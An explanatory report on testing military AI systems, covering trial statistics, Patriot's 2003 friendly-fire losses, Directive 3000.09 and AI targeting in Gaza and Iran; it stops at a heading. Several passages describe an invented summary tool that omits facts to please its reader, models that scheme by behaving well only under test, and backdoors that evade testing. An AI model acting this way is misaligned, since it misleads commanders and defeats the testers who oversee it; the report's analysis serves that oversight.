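# Verifying AI systems' reliability and intentions before governments and militaries rely on them

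## What must be checked before a military relies on an AI system

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose targets, analyse intelligence, write military software and help design weapons. Verifying such a system means gathering evidence, before anyone relies on it, that it works as required and has the goals its users assume. The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon (called the Department of War in official documents since September 2025), has decades of practice in checking that systems work as required. In a procedure called test and evaluation, its staff measure a system's performance and judge whether it is fit for use. Checking a system's goals is a newer task. It became pressing once governments began buying frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because developers train these models on data instead of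 programming their behaviour line by line.

### Reliability and intentions

A buyer has to check both an AI system's reliability and its intentions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as the "ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". A system's intentions are the goals its behaviour serves across situations, including untested ones. Having intentions in this sense doesn't require consciousness. A chess program has them because its moves serve the goal of checkmate whatever the opponent plays.

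An invented example shows how an AI system can pass reliability tests while its behaviour serves the wrong goal. An army headquarters buys a tool that reads four hundred field reports overnight and writes a two-page summary for the commander. Testers run it on a thousand old sets of reports and check every sentence against the originals. Names, places and times are right in all but a handful, and the tool always finishes before dawn, so it is reliable by the terms of the contract. But the developer trained it by rewarding summaries that officers rated highly, and officers gave slightly better ratings to summaries that agreed with what they already believed. The tool's behaviour therefore serves the goal of pleasing its reader. On most days this makes no difference, because a full and accurate summary pleases the reader. But on the morning of an advance, three of the four hundred reports mention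 tanks in a village the commander believes is empty, and the tool leaves the tanks out of its summary. The testers' check would not catch the omission, because every sentence in the summary is true.

If the contract had required completeness as well as accuracy, this would be an ordinary reliability failure, and nobody would need to discuss the tool's intentions. Any failure that somebody foresees can be handled this way. But a tool can please its reader in many ways, such as softening a casualty estimate or putting an awkward report in the last paragraph, and the contract covers only the ones its drafters thought of. A buyer who knew the tool's goal could predict its behaviour in cases the contract doesn't cover.

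Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, make much the same distinction for combat systems. They propose that a system pass separate gates for "justified confidence", meaning evidence that it performs its function reliably, and "alignment", meaning that its objectives and behaviour match what commanders intend. In their example, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires and must not "creatively" look for targets outside its authorisation.

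The White House memorandum, which is mostly about getting AI into service faster, defines three more terms. Robustness is the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", even outside the intended operating conditions. This extends reliability to more situations but doesn't concern the system's goals. Controllability is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it when needed. It matters a good deal if a system's goals turn out to be wrong, but it depends on somebody noticing the problem, and the page in front of the commander in the example shows no sign of one. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.

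Of the four definitions, only the one for steerability mentions objectives, and it describes only the ability to shape them. A developer could have that ability and still shape a system's objectives badly, or secretly shape them to serve one person. None of the definitions calls for evidence of what the objectives actually are. The White House says testing must assure reliability and four properties from computer security and engineering. It does not include steerability, which it names as a research priority.

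### The stages of military testing

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF [Department of the Air Force] AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the fixed order in which the US Air Force has tested its weapons for most of the past seventy years. Engineers begin with developmental testing, checking the parts and then the whole system against the technical specification and the contract. For an aircraft, they establish above all that it is safe to fly. In operational testing, which follows, representative crews use the system in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange, and independent evaluators judge whether it can carry out its mission. A system that fails goes back to developmental testing, while one that passes is cleared for fielding. The service later declares that an ordinary unit can use the system effectively. It may be years more before the service declares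 that the system can do everything its designers promised.

This order of work rests on assumptions that are reasonable for aircraft. One is that the design stays fixed, so the squadron receives the same aircraft that passed the test. The Department of Defense's developmental test office says on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that, for AI, constant change makes fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past".

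Testers also assume that they know the conditions of use. They can describe an aircraft's limits as a range of altitudes, speeds and weather, measure at some points within that range and estimate the rest. They know from physics where the estimates will go wrong, for instance near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that no theory predicts this for most machine learning. Poor performance may appear intermittently in the middle of the range, between two points where the system did well. Standard test designs therefore tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are. Browne and Bailey similarly criticize Technology Readiness Levels, the Pentagon's nine-step scale of maturity, because an AI model can reach level seven, a prototype working in an operational environment,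 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

The last assumption is that the object does not react to being tested, which is obviously true of an artillery shell. A language model, however, receives its test as text, which may contain signs that it is a test. Researchers call a model's recognition of those signs evaluation awareness, and it can change how the model behaves.

The National Academies concluded that procedures that sharply separate developmental from operational testing fail when the Air Force applies them to AI, however well they worked for other weapons.

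### How many trials are enough

Suppose the headquarters will accept one seriously misleading summary in 10,000. If the tool fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent of one another, then the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

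To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below a small value p, testers need about 3/p trials without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. They therefore need about 300 trials to show a rate below one in 100, 30,000 for one in 10,000, and three million for one in a million. If one trial fails, the 30,000 rises to roughly 47,000.

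Here, "95% confidence" means that a tool with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would get through the whole test only one time in twenty. It does not mean that a tool that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a summary with its sources, thirty thousand trials would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's working time. A computer can score the trials where the right answer is a date or a grid reference, but judging whether an omission misleads takes a person, or a second AI model whose own mistakes then affect the result. Even a completed test supports the conclusion only under conditions that often don't hold in military use.

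**Changed conditions.** The test result applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose the test included no transcripts of intercepted radio traffic, but these make up a fifth of the tool's work at the front, and it fails on one in a hundred of them. The failure rate in the field is then at least one in 500, twenty times the rate the test appeared to rule out. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (National Academies, 2023) gives the simpler example of a model with no training data from freezing weather, which will be inaccurate in the cold. It adds that AI models cannot robustly detect when an input is unlike their training data, so an operator should not count on a warning.

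**Correlated failures.** Testers short of material may produce 30,000 cases by varying 300 old incidents. If the tool succeeds or fails on each incident as a whole, they have run only 300 independent trials and can claim at best a failure rate below one in 100. Failures can also be correlated in use, as when forty headquarters with copies of the same tool all receive a misleading summary on the same morning.

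Trial results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, every retraining changes a model's performance, and testers generally cannot predict by how much. *Definitions and Perspectives* (National Academies, 2023) treats a retrained model as a new version that needs a new evaluation. Taken strictly, this means testers must restart their count of clean trials after each retraining. If a supplier updates the model every month, testers would need a thousand clean trials a day.

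Hardly anyone who writes about military testing now defends checking a system only once, before deployment. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, calls a single check "dangerously insufficient" and wants testing to continue throughout a system's life, though Callahan's employer, Scale AI, builds such tests. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has no such commercial interest and has also urged the Pentagon to rewrite its weapons-testing policy around repeated testing. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the GAO report's 13 recommendations, partly with five and not at all with one.

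**Different behaviour under test.** Repeated testing partly solves the other problems, but not this one. If a model behaves differently under test than in use, the trials measure the wrong failure rate, and running 300,000 of them instead of 30,000 does not help. Browne and Bailey's gate for alignment has the same weakness. They admit that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible, and suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing shows no violation of certain constraints. This test also relies on a run of failure-free trials, so it has all the limits of that method.

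### Why nobody can read a model's goals off its code

Testers could check older software by reading the rules in the program. They can't do this with machine learning because, as the Department of Defense explains, developers no longer design a procedure for finding the best answer, but let a model learn one from a large number of examples, with corrections for wrong outputs.

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict how a text continues. The parameters start out random. During training, the developer's software takes a passage from an enormous collection of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The software then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the model continues text well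 and has learned grammar, facts and some skill at reasoning. In a second stage, which uses a form of reinforcement learning, the developers have the model answer questions and carry out tasks, score the results with human raters or automatic checks, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Developers train a model by scoring its outputs, without ever writing down a goal. The score depends on the output, regardless of what in the parameters produced it. Two models can therefore earn identical scores throughout training, one because it summarises faithfully and the other because it pleases the reader. They behave differently only when those aims conflict.

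Reading the program would not help a tester tell the two models apart, because both run on the same instructions for multiplying and adding numbers. The models differ in their parameters, of which there may be billions. A parameter in an ordinary statistical model usually has a meaning, such as how much each extra square metre adds to the price of a house, but according to the guidebook, the parameters of these models have no natural interpretation.

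Mathematical proof can get around this for small systems. If analysts can state which combination of outputs would be hazardous, they can sometimes prove that a network will never produce it. Researchers have verified safety properties this way for a network of 10,000 artificial neurons. Large language models are orders of magnitude larger, and nobody knows how to express "does not mislead the commander" as a combination of outputs.

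Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The summary tool is misaligned but does not conceal it, so a tester who happened to try the right case would catch the problem. A worse problem is scheming, in which a model deliberately conceals misaligned goals from the people who test or supervise it. A scheming version of the tool would write complete summaries whenever its input looked like a test.

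A backdoor can also give testers false confidence, even if the model has no goals of its own. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and an adversary can plant one by tampering with the training data. The National Academies judge it intractable to test against every possible trigger, and a rough calculation supports this. If the trigger is three particular words in a row, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion combinations. A test of 30,000 cases with a thousand words each contains at most 30 million of them, or 0.003%. The Academies recommend making such attacks hard to carry out and adding monitors that detect a drop in performance while a system is in use. These monitors are meant for attacks that degrade performance overall, so they would probably miss a backdoor that altered one summary a year.

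### What testers can see

What testers can learn beyond a count of failures depends on their access to the system. With black-box access they can only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough for every trial described so far, and for red-teaming, in which testers hunt for failures and use each result to choose the next attempt. They can also alter an input slightly and see how the output changes, for example by moving the tank sightings to a village the commander does not care about. But intentions matter in the situations testers have not tried. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, argues that black-box systems prevent testers from drawing conclusions about those situations.

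White-box access also lets testers inspect the system's parameters and its intermediate calculations for any given input. They can then compute which parts of an input most influenced the output, and look for internal signs of hidden behaviour. Nobody can fully interpret these numbers, so white-box access improves the odds of finding a bad goal but doesn't guarantee it. The training records may be as useful. In the invented example, testers would have found the problem fastest by asking what the developer rewarded.

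Suppliers do not always hand these things over. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary restrictions had already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for their testers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, instructs test organisations to work with programme managers on contract terms that would give testers the training data, trained parameters and training methods. As issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning. It therefore excludes a language model that writes intelligence summaries, which is generative AI and has usually been trained with reinforcement learning as well. The Pentagon intended to extend the manual to both when test procedures for them matured. Two months later, its guidebook described the testing of generative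 AI as "still in its infancy".

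## The Patriot missile in 2003 and the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. Patriot is a ground-based system of radar, computers and missile launchers that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. The version used in Iraq followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data. The Army had tested and revised the system for about twenty years. The two losses show how hard it is to verify a system's reliability, even when its goals are not in doubt.

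### How Patriot came to fire on friendly aircraft

An incoming missile leaves a crew very little time, so Patriot's software automates most steps of an engagement. It measures an object's speed, height and course and compares them with stored criteria to classify the object as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's emissions). The battery can also send a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which an allied aircraft's transponder should answer. The crew sit in a windowless shelter and see only symbols on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends an engagement and an operator decides whether to launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless an operator stops it.

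On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004).

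The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Engineers had based them on missiles in use worldwide, although the threat from Iraq would have justified much tighter criteria. The board thought the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without warning its crew. The Patriot battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

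The crew could have held their fire, and the board judged that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its course changed. But the Army had taught them to fire early and trust the computer, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first rule on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that when the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" so that they could fire if necessary. The battery was in automatic mode, so the computer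 fired without an order to fire.

A person approved the launch that hit the Tornado, so requiring human approval for each launch would not have prevented that loss, though it might have saved the F/A-18.

### Why testing had not prevented the losses

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It judged the defence against ballistic missiles a success, as Patriot had engaged nine and hit at least eight. It criticised the IFF equipment, poor sharing of information between batteries and the rest of the air defence network, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavier missile attacks than Iraq mounted. It recommended giving operators more control.

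The Army had evidence of some of these problems earlier and did not act on it. The board noted that IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it permanently. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the software's trouble with classifying objects was also known from testing.

Testers were much less likely to find out how often these faults would combine to kill someone. For the Tornado to be shot down, its transponder had to fail silently while the aircraft descended towards a battery that lacked its usual communications and whose software had loose criteria. Such a coincidence is very unlikely on any one flight, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with some sixty Patriot batteries, and the Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries had millions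 of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, two losses amount to a failure rate of one in a million. By the formula in the previous section, testers would have needed three million trials without a failure to show that the rate was lower.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued its first general rule on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It replaced this in January 2023 with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both versions are meant to reduce "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, as in both Patriot losses.

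The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator can watch it and stop it, as with Patriot in automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

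The directive requires all these weapons to be designed so that their commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate" precisely. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 US statement to the United Nations that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. A commander may be able to meet the requirement by deciding beforehand where, when and against what to release a weapon. The directive therefore doesn't require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. It also doesn't ban any type of weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense when the 2023 version came out.

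Testing must take place under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. It must show that the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or seeks further instructions. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of minimum thresholds, and it explains that minimising failures means reducing them to "acceptable levels", since a weapon that never fired would be safe but useless. This is sensible, but testers cannot work out from it whether 300 trials are enough or whether they need 300,000.

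After the first operational tests, any further change to the weapon requires "appropriate" testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. If a change creates a new operating state, the Pentagon's operational test office can order tests of that state, which were compulsory in 2012. This approach suits software when engineers can list its operating states, such as searching, tracking and firing. A retrained neural network may recognise different objects as targets while keeping the same states. For such cases the directive relies on a more general duty to monitor the weapon and judge when it needs more testing.

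Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Four kinds of weapon don't need these reviews:

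- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

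A Patriot battery guarding an air base appears to fit the exemption for defending bases. The Army would still have to test it, but this directive would not require senior officials to review its autonomy.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 rule excluded the legal part of those reviews from the waiver. The 2023 version drops that exception, but separately requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of their weapons.

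### An imagined drone and the flow chart

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over a valley for up to two hours and attacks any mobile rocket launcher it recognises, even after jamming has cut its radio link.

The first questions in the chart are whether an earlier approval covers the weapon and whether the Army intends it only for semi-autonomous use. The drone is new, so no earlier approval covers it. It would count as semi-autonomous, and need no senior review, if an operator chose a particular group of launchers before take-off. But "any rocket launcher in the valley" describes a type of target, so the drone is autonomous. The next two questions concern supervised defence of bases and vehicles, and this drone searches for targets without supervision. The last exemption covers only non-lethal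 force, and the drone carries a warhead. It therefore needs both reviews.

In the first review, the officials check that the design keeps the drone within its valley and its two-hour limit, that its method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to, say, civilian lorries, and that the Army has a test plan and a preliminary legal review. The Army then builds and tests the drone. In the second review, the officials check whether operators have shown that they can use it with appropriate judgment, how reliable it was under realistic conditions, and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The Army must also have completed the legal review and have a way to monitor changes in the drone's data and surroundings.

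If the Army later retrains the drone to attack supply lorries as well, the drone would very probably fall outside its original approval and need both reviews again. It is harder to tell whether retraining it on newer pictures of rocket launchers would require new reviews. The directive requires them only if the algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones, and it gives no way to measure the difference. The effect of retraining is hard to predict, so officials may need new test results before they can decide whether the difference is substantial.

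The boundary of semi-autonomous use can be just as unclear. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent against a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. An operator selected the formation, but it is uncertain whether the drones may now search the area for its individual tanks.

### Where the directive stops

The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines or autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The last exclusion matters most for frontier models. If software inside a weapon ranks targets, the weapon is at least semi-autonomous and the directive covers it. But a general-purpose model that reads intelligence on a headquarters computer and recommends targets to officers probably falls outside the directive, because it doesn't fire anything.

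*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon would then have to test it under the directive. The senior officials might not have to review it, because a system is semi-autonomous and exempt if an officer approves every target. The Tornado's crew died under much the same arrangement, in which a computer classified the target and a person decided to fire.

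The directive also does not require evidence of a system's own goals. Its references to "intentions" mean those of commanders and operators. The closest it comes to a check on goals is requiring technology to be appropriately "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Engineers could meet that requirement for Patriot by showing the rules they had written, but nobody yet knows how to meet it in full for a large language model.

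### The revision ordered for September 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the memorandum cited at the start of the previous section, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. Three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 text. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so it is unclear whether the revision is finished or what it would change.

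Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June about the danger of rushing. He requested details of safeguards under any revision of the directive that speeds up fielding, "compresses" testing or limits commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). He also asked, according to his office, how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against American troops. The Patriot's record in 2003 suggests that shorter testing would make friendly fire harder to prevent, since even long testing and two decades of service had not prevented it.

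The previous revision was milder than some had expected. It added the flow chart and a working group to help officials through the reviews. Klare (2023), writing for the Arms Control Association, thought the revision was meant to make autonomous weapons easier to field.

### The Senate's provisions

Congress may put parts of the directive into law, and the Pentagon could not then change those parts by itself. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill with a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the section as broadly supportive of such weapons. The section would make the existing senior reviews a legal requirement and specify what human judgment involves. Operators would need to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have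 to record how it selected targets. The section would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Another provision would set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help with the problem that Patriot's testers could not solve. Near misses are usually far more common than deaths, so a record of them can reveal a rare fault in time to prevent deaths, if someone acts on the reports.

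The draft would give much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office. Liang reports that in the same year the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version is weaker because it would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but let it decide more of the details. Congress had not passed a final bill by early December.

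### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is reorganising itself to buy and use autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, presents it as a response to a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology. Vincent (2026) obtained a memorandum of 30 November and reports its timetable in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. A new command of this kind requires an act of Congress, but according to the memorandum, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

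None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing. The new command would still have to obey Directive 3000.09, which applies to the whole department. But the directive assigns the duty of testing weapons and submitting them for review to the armed services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" too. If these include developing weapons, the revised directive should explicitly give the command the same duties.

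### The understanding between the United States and China

The one recent international step is much vaguer than the directive. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026). No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, though China, in its account, mentioned keeping AI "always under human control".

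Without a written text, neither government can know what it has promised or how the other might check it. A requirement for human involvement could mean that an officer approves each target, or only that an officer switches the system on. Even the stricter reading would allow what happened to the Tornado. The crew that fired on it had a minute to decide, their screen showed the wrong symbol, and they had been trained to believe it.

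## AI target selection in Gaza and Iran

Officers had to judge thousands of targets that software had helped to find, in Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran from February 2026. Much of this software, unlike Patriot's, had learned from data. A person still approved the strikes in both campaigns. The value of that approval depends on what the officer knew besides the software's output.

### How Lavender scored people

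Most of what the public knows about Lavender, an Israeli program for marking people as suspected militants, comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The magazine and its sister publication, Local Call, interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers said Lavender processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

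This kind of target-selection program starts with people whom intelligence staff already believe to be militants, finds characteristics they share and searches for those characteristics in everyone else. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a similar machine in a book. Its clues included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

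The score therefore measures how closely someone resembles the people in the training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in that data. If so, making calls in a pattern like a rescue worker's could raise someone's score, and Lavender would have been trained to find a wider group than fighters.

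Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. One of them, whom the magazine calls B., said superiors kept demanding more targets, and that on days when the list ran out, the army attacked people with lower scores. At its peak, the list held about 37,000 people.

### What 90% accuracy could mean

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, army intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged that it had correctly identified 90% as affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the list.

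Random sampling is the right method, and a few hundred cases give a fairly precise answer. For a sample of 300, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.017

so the 95% margin is about 3.4 percentage points either way, or from 86.6% to 93.4%. With 500 cases it would be 2.6 points. An error rate of 10% across 37,000 entries means 3,700 wrong ones, and the margin for a sample of 300 stretches that to between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. A bigger sample would have narrowed the range without telling the army much that it didn't already know. It had a decent estimate of how often the list was wrong, by its own test, and accepted the rate.

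The army did not attack everyone on the list, so the 3,700 is not an estimate of people killed by mistake. It also excludes the families and neighbours of people whom Lavender had marked correctly. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The sampling error is also the smallest of the uncertainties. The check covered only the list as it stood that day, and lowering the cut-off adds people who look less like known militants. Suppose the army tested a list of 20,000 people that was 90% right, then lowered the cut-off and added 17,000 more, only 70% of whom were militants. The full list would contain 7,100 wrong entries, or 19%, even though the original check was accurate.

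It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the 90% in one place as accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and in another treats the remaining 10% as people outside its military wing. These standards differ because Hamas also governed Gaza, so a policeman might be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing.

Whichever test they used, the checkers are unlikely to have had a membership roll to check the list against. They had intelligence, probably including some of the same phone records and files that Lavender used. "Accuracy" would then mean that analysts agreed with the program nine times in ten. Where a shared record was wrong, both would make the same mistake and the check would miss it. If that had happened in one in twenty of the confirmed cases, the true error rate would be 14.5%, or about 5,400 people.

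B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. An analyst who checks the files and confirms that the phone's owner belongs to Hamas will not learn who is carrying it that night.

### The twenty-second review

B. told +972 Magazine that at one stage he spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking only that the target was a man, which he could tell from the voice. The army assumed that any woman on the list was an error, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The check would therefore detect the mistake if a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not if it had passed to his brother.

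At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Another officer defended the practice by saying that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". But if a proper check took half an hour, a hundred analysts working eight hours a day could have finished the whole list in 23 days, though the army may not have had that many to spare. The officer's other reason, that a junior militant was not worth the manpower, seems closer to the truth.

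The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a reply to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm case by case.

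The first part of this denial is hard to accept as stated, because +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. The part about procedure is harder to judge. Even if directives require an independent examination, officers under pressure may not carry it out.

The officers' account also calls for caution. They said approval to use the list wholesale came about two weeks into the war, yet one of them said mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute the results to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Even on this more favourable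 reading, the commanders knowingly accepted a list with many errors.

### What Maven and Claude did in the war with Iran

The US used a broader system in Iran, Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. In 2024, Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select a box, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Staff previously had to move this information between eight or nine systems.

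Anthropic's language model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. A language model lets users ask questions in ordinary words, search documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use the combined system to list targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

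The Decoder summarises press reports that the system also supplied coordinates, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. These accounts mostly describe Maven and Claude together, so it is hard to tell which did what. The Pentagon has since ordered Claude's removal from its networks in a dispute over contract terms but kept Maven, and by September 2026 all US combatant commands were using it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

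*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. It's less clear how much of that pace was due to Maven. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before, while Kane and Chaudhry put it at more than twice the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If American forces came close to half the pace 23 years earlier, the tenfold figure is too high.

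In Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, before the war, a targeting cell of about 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. This is an impressive gain in output per person, but it doesn't measure how many of the targets were wrong. CSIS asserts that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rate. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that during the war the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

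Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said humans would always make the final decisions, according to RTÉ. The table shows how long they would have had for each target if they worked around the clock and reviewed each one once. It includes a claim that Maven has since made 5,000 targets a day possible, which Kane and Chaudhry take from a book on the programme.

| Pace | Targets per day | One reviewer | Twenty reviewers |
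|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Average over 38 days | 342 | 4 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Claimed maximum | 5,000 | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |

More than one person presumably reviewed the targets, but the Pentagon does not appear to have disclosed how many did. Twenty reviewers working around the clock could have spent 29 minutes on each of the first day's targets, which is enough for a real check, though twelve-hour shifts would cut that to 14 minutes. Planners may also have examined many of these targets long before the war, leaving less to review on the day, but an early review is only useful if the site hasn't changed since.

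### The school at Minab

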